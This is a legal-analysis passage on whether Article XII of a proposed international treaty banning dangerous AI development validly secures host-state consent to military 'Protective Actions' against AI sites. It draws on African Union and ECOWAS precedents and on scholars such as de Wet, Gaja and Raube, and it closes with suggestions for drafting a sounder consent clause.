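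Article XII is probably too unclear to count as consent given in advance, because the International Law Commission requires consent to be clearly established. The article "authorizes" Protective Actions against members as well as outsiders, so a state that ratifies it has arguably agreed to such actions on its own soil. But the same sentence also authorizes action against states that have not joined the treaty, so the authority it claims to give cannot depend on the target's consent.

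An added sentence could fix that by having each member expressly consent to Protective Actions on its territory. Whether this would help depends on what the host wants at the time of the action.

### If the host agrees at the time

Suppose the host state has joined the treaty, a company there is defying the ban, and the state's president asks another member to destroy the company's site. If her request is valid, it removes the host's objection under Article 2(4) even without the treaty.

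The treaty could still help in limited ways. If the host's legislature ratified it, the host's president would have a better answer to a constitutional objection like the one Guatemala's president raised about joint operations. The treaty would also help prove what the host's president had agreed to, and other members would have promised not to retaliate. But neither the treaty nor her own request could make it lawful to kill the night-shift workers.

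### If the host refuses or stays silent

Most of the debate about treaty consent comes from Africa. Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, gives the Union a right, by decision of its Assembly of leaders, to intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. A 1999 protocol of the West African bloc ECOWAS also covers the overthrow of an elected government. Opinio Juris' *Why Art. 4(h) of the AU's Constitutive Act Does Not Support UHI* (2018) takes the simplest view, that members "may not like that use of force, but they have consented to it."

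The fullest defense of that position followed a coup in Niger in July 2023, when ECOWAS threatened to use force to restore the elected president. Buchan and Tsagourias (2023), in *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent*, argue that Niger had consented to such force by accepting the protocol, and that this consent survived the change of government because it belonged to the state. Niger could leave ECOWAS by the treaty's procedure, but the protocol would apply until it had left. They also argue that requiring a second consent would make the clause useless, since a government that has just seized power is unlikely to invite foreign troops to remove it.

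The Institut de droit international takes the opposite position in its Rhodes resolution, which requires a fresh request in each case even where a treaty exists. Erika de Wet, a professor of international law at the University of Graz, similarly concludes in a 2020 book that customary law also requires the host's consent at the time of the operation. She calls treaty provisions that give consent in advance "pro-invasion" clauses. Her main evidence is what African states have done. Her earlier *Evolving Role of ECOWAS and the SADC in Peace Operations* found that the recognized government had consented to every intervention she examined by ECOWAS and its southern African counterpart.

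Much of the evidence comes from two cases. When Senegal intervened in the Gambia in 2017, it cited President Barrow's appeal for help, although the ECOWAS protocol was available. In December 2015, the African Union told Burundi to accept a force to protect civilians or face intervention under Article 4(h) of the Union's Constitutive Act. Burundi refused, and the next month the Union decided not to send the force.

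These cases show that African governments prefer to get fresh consent, but not that they think the law requires it. An invited force is less likely to have to fight its way in, which is reason enough to seek consent. Buchan and Tsagourias add that it was doubtful whether the violence in Burundi was grave enough for Article 4(h), and that very few states objected to the threat on legal grounds. In his *Book Review*, James Green broadly admires de Wet's book and accepts that fresh consent is common, but he also doubts that so little practice can establish a binding rule.

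A deeper objection rests on the peremptory status of the ban on force. Giorgio Gaja, then the International Law Commission's rapporteur on international organizations, wrote in a 2006 United Nations report that a state may consent to a specific intervention, but that a general consent letting another state intervene "on its own initiative" conflicts with the peremptory norm. He thought regional organizations might be an exception if their power to use force was part of their members' political integration, and gave Article 4(h) as a possible example. Olivier Corten likewise argues that only consent given at the time of an attack can keep it from counting as force against the host.

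Buchan and Tsagourias deny that the ban on force is peremptory. Even if it is, they see no difference between the two kinds of consent, since both permit the same military action. They also point out that the Security Council's own power to use force comes from a treaty.

The first reply is defensible, but the second does not account for who makes the decision. A president who asks for a strike on one building has decided on that strike, whereas a general clause leaves the decision to the attacker. The comparison with the Security Council is a good answer where a collective body decides, as the African Union's Assembly does. It does little to defend Article XII, which lets any single member act on its own reading of the evidence. Gaja thought almost exactly this arrangement unlawful.

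The closest precedents for Article XII therefore come from outside Africa. Svenja Raube cites two in *An International Law Assessment of ECOWAS' Threat to Use Force in Niger*, published by Just Security. When Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, it relied on a 1960 treaty that made it a guarantor of the island's constitutional order. In 2019 it justified its offensive in northern Syria partly by citing a 1998 agreement that let it take "all necessary security measures" within five kilometers of the border. Raube writes that states have mainly used such clauses to dominate weaker neighbors.

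Raube thinks that advance consent is a sufficient legal basis until the host revokes it, and that the host may do so at any time, regardless of the treaty's withdrawal rules. Her middle position is the most convincing because it gives the treaty clause some effect, unlike de Wet's, and leaves the final decision to the state whose territory is at stake, unlike Buchan and Tsagourias's.

On Raube's view, a host that refuses a strike has revoked its consent, and the strike is unlawful unless it has another basis. If the host has said nothing, its advance consent still stands. But a government that learns of the operation only when the strike happens cannot revoke its consent in time. Silence should count as continued consent only if the attacker told the host what it planned and gave it time to object. Article XII does not require this.

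Niyo (2025), in *More Stick and Less Carrot*, asks whether soldiers who have overthrown a government can revoke a clause meant to stop them, and suggests that the law should restrict their right to do so for a time. A similar problem could arise with AI if a government were secretly funding the banned project, and one could likewise deny that government the right to revoke. This analogy is risky, though, because a coup happens in public, whereas a secret project may be only an allegation. An attacker could then override the host's refusal just by accusing it of funding the project.

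The argument that requiring fresh consent would make the clause useless is weakest for a private site. A company that defies the ban is also defying its own government, which has good reason to want it stopped. If that government still refuses a foreign strike, it probably thinks that its police can stop the company or that the evidence is wrong, and either would justify not bombing.

### If the host never joined

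A treaty cannot create obligations for a state that is not a party to it, so Article XII cannot establish a nonmember's consent to a strike on its soil. A nonmember can still consent separately by inviting a strike.

Without an invitation, the coalition would need Security Council authorization or a valid claim of self-defense. Authorization is more realistic than usual because the two states leading the coalition both have vetoes and would presumably not use them, though Britain, France or Russia could still block a resolution. Even lawyers who accept self-defense before an attack usually require, in the classic formula Niyo quotes, a necessity that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Article XII requires only that someone imminently intends to begin activities aimed at developing a dangerous system, which is several steps short of an attack.

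The precedents that Scher and colleagues list include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that states sometimes attack dangerous programs without the host's consent, but not that such attacks are lawful.

How a treaty treats non-members could also undermine its members' consent. Scher and colleagues say that one incentive to join is being able to make and own AI chips "without a protective response from other states." If that response might be an air strike, a government that joined reluctantly could argue that it did so under an unlawful threat of force. If that argument succeeded, the treaty would be void for that government, including any consent to strikes.

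### The promise not to call it aggression

In paragraph 8 of Article XII, members agree that Protective Actions that follow the article's rules "are not construed as an act of aggression" and do not entitle anyone to use force in return. They also promise not to answer such actions with reprisals or sanctions.

The promise has some value between members. A third member could not cite the strike as a reason to attack the state that carried it out, and the host would find it harder to complain about a strike it had approved at the time. If the agreement also contained express consent, paragraph 8 would help confirm that members had meant to give it.

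But the paragraph covers less than it seems to. Aggression is only the gravest form of unlawful force, so a strike could breach Article 2(4) without being aggression. Members also do not promise to drop claims for compensation. The promise applies only to strikes that meet the article's requirements, and an angry host would deny that the strike met them. The Executive Council would review the strike later, but if the United States or China had carried it out, the attacker would be judging its own conduct. In the meantime, a host that believed it was the victim of an armed attack would probably claim its right of self-defense and shoot back.

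The wording has also become softer. In an earlier version, Article XII on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the actions "shall not be construed" as aggression. The later version uses "are not" instead. Treaty drafters normally use "shall" for binding duties, so "are not" leaves more room to argue that the sentence only describes what members expect.

No treaty wording could have much effect outside the membership. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter obligations prevail over its other treaties, so if a strike breaches Article 2(4), members cannot agree among themselves that it does not. Niyo notes that valid consent would avoid this conflict because the force would not breach Article 2(4), so the question is still whether the host consented. The Security Council could still call the strike aggression, and so could a nonmember whose territory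 the missile hit.

### Drafting a safer clause

A treaty could make advance consent more likely to withstand these objections, but each improvement would slow a strike or make the threat of one less frightening.

The most important change is to require a request from the host for each strike. This would satisfy de Wet and the Institut, and largely answer Gaja's objection. But it would give the host a veto, and the company may hear of the plan while officials are discussing it. As a compromise, the treaty could require that the host be asked before each strike and given 24 hours to answer, the same time the draft allows for admitting inspectors. If the host didn't answer, its advance consent would stand. The Institut would reject this, but Raube's reasoning supports it, and it would prevent a host from blocking action by staying silent. A host could still stop the strike by refusing, so the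 treaty would deter a defiant company much better than a defiant government.

Each member should also name, when it joins, the office that may request or approve a strike, and a deputy in case nobody there can be reached. This would prevent the kind of dispute that arose in Pakistan over whether the army could agree to what ministers opposed. It takes almost no time in normal conditions. In a crisis, though, the company's allies would know which two officials to pressure.

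The consent should list the places, targets and means that it covers. Members would already have to declare their large chip clusters, so it could apply to those and to any hidden cluster that inspectors had confirmed. It could allow foreign forces to cut the power, seize the chips or disable the machines remotely, but forbid them to bomb an occupied building. However, the coalition may not have time to inspect a hidden site, and a company that read the list could prevent bombing by keeping staff in the building day and night. The draft lets the Executive Council amend the agreement by its own consensus, but the Council should not be able to change these limits. Otherwise the United States and China could widen the consent of states that had never agreed to the new text.

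The safest withdrawal rule is that a host can immediately cancel its consent to the use of force, even if leaving the rest of the treaty takes longer. The danger is that it will cancel just before a strike. A notice period would deter more, and Buchan and Tsagourias would presumably uphold it, but a state that relied on one would be attacking a host that was openly objecting. It would be better for cancellation to trigger other consequences, such as an immediate inspection and a halt to chip deliveries.

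The draft requires a public statement but does not mention reporting to the Security Council. This is strange because the draft relies on Article 51, which requires such a report. A clause based on consent should require the same report, with the host's request attached. Sending the report as the operation begins would preserve surprise. However, the report would give other states something definite to dispute, which some governments would see as a drawback.

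Finally, the clause should give the host's police the first chance to stop the project, unless the host confirms that they can't. Scher and colleagues put sanctions and visa bans before force, but these work slowly and mostly pressure governments. A police raid takes hours or days, during which the company might send a copy of its system abroad. The clause could reduce that risk by requiring the host to cut the site's network connections and power at once, before the police go in.
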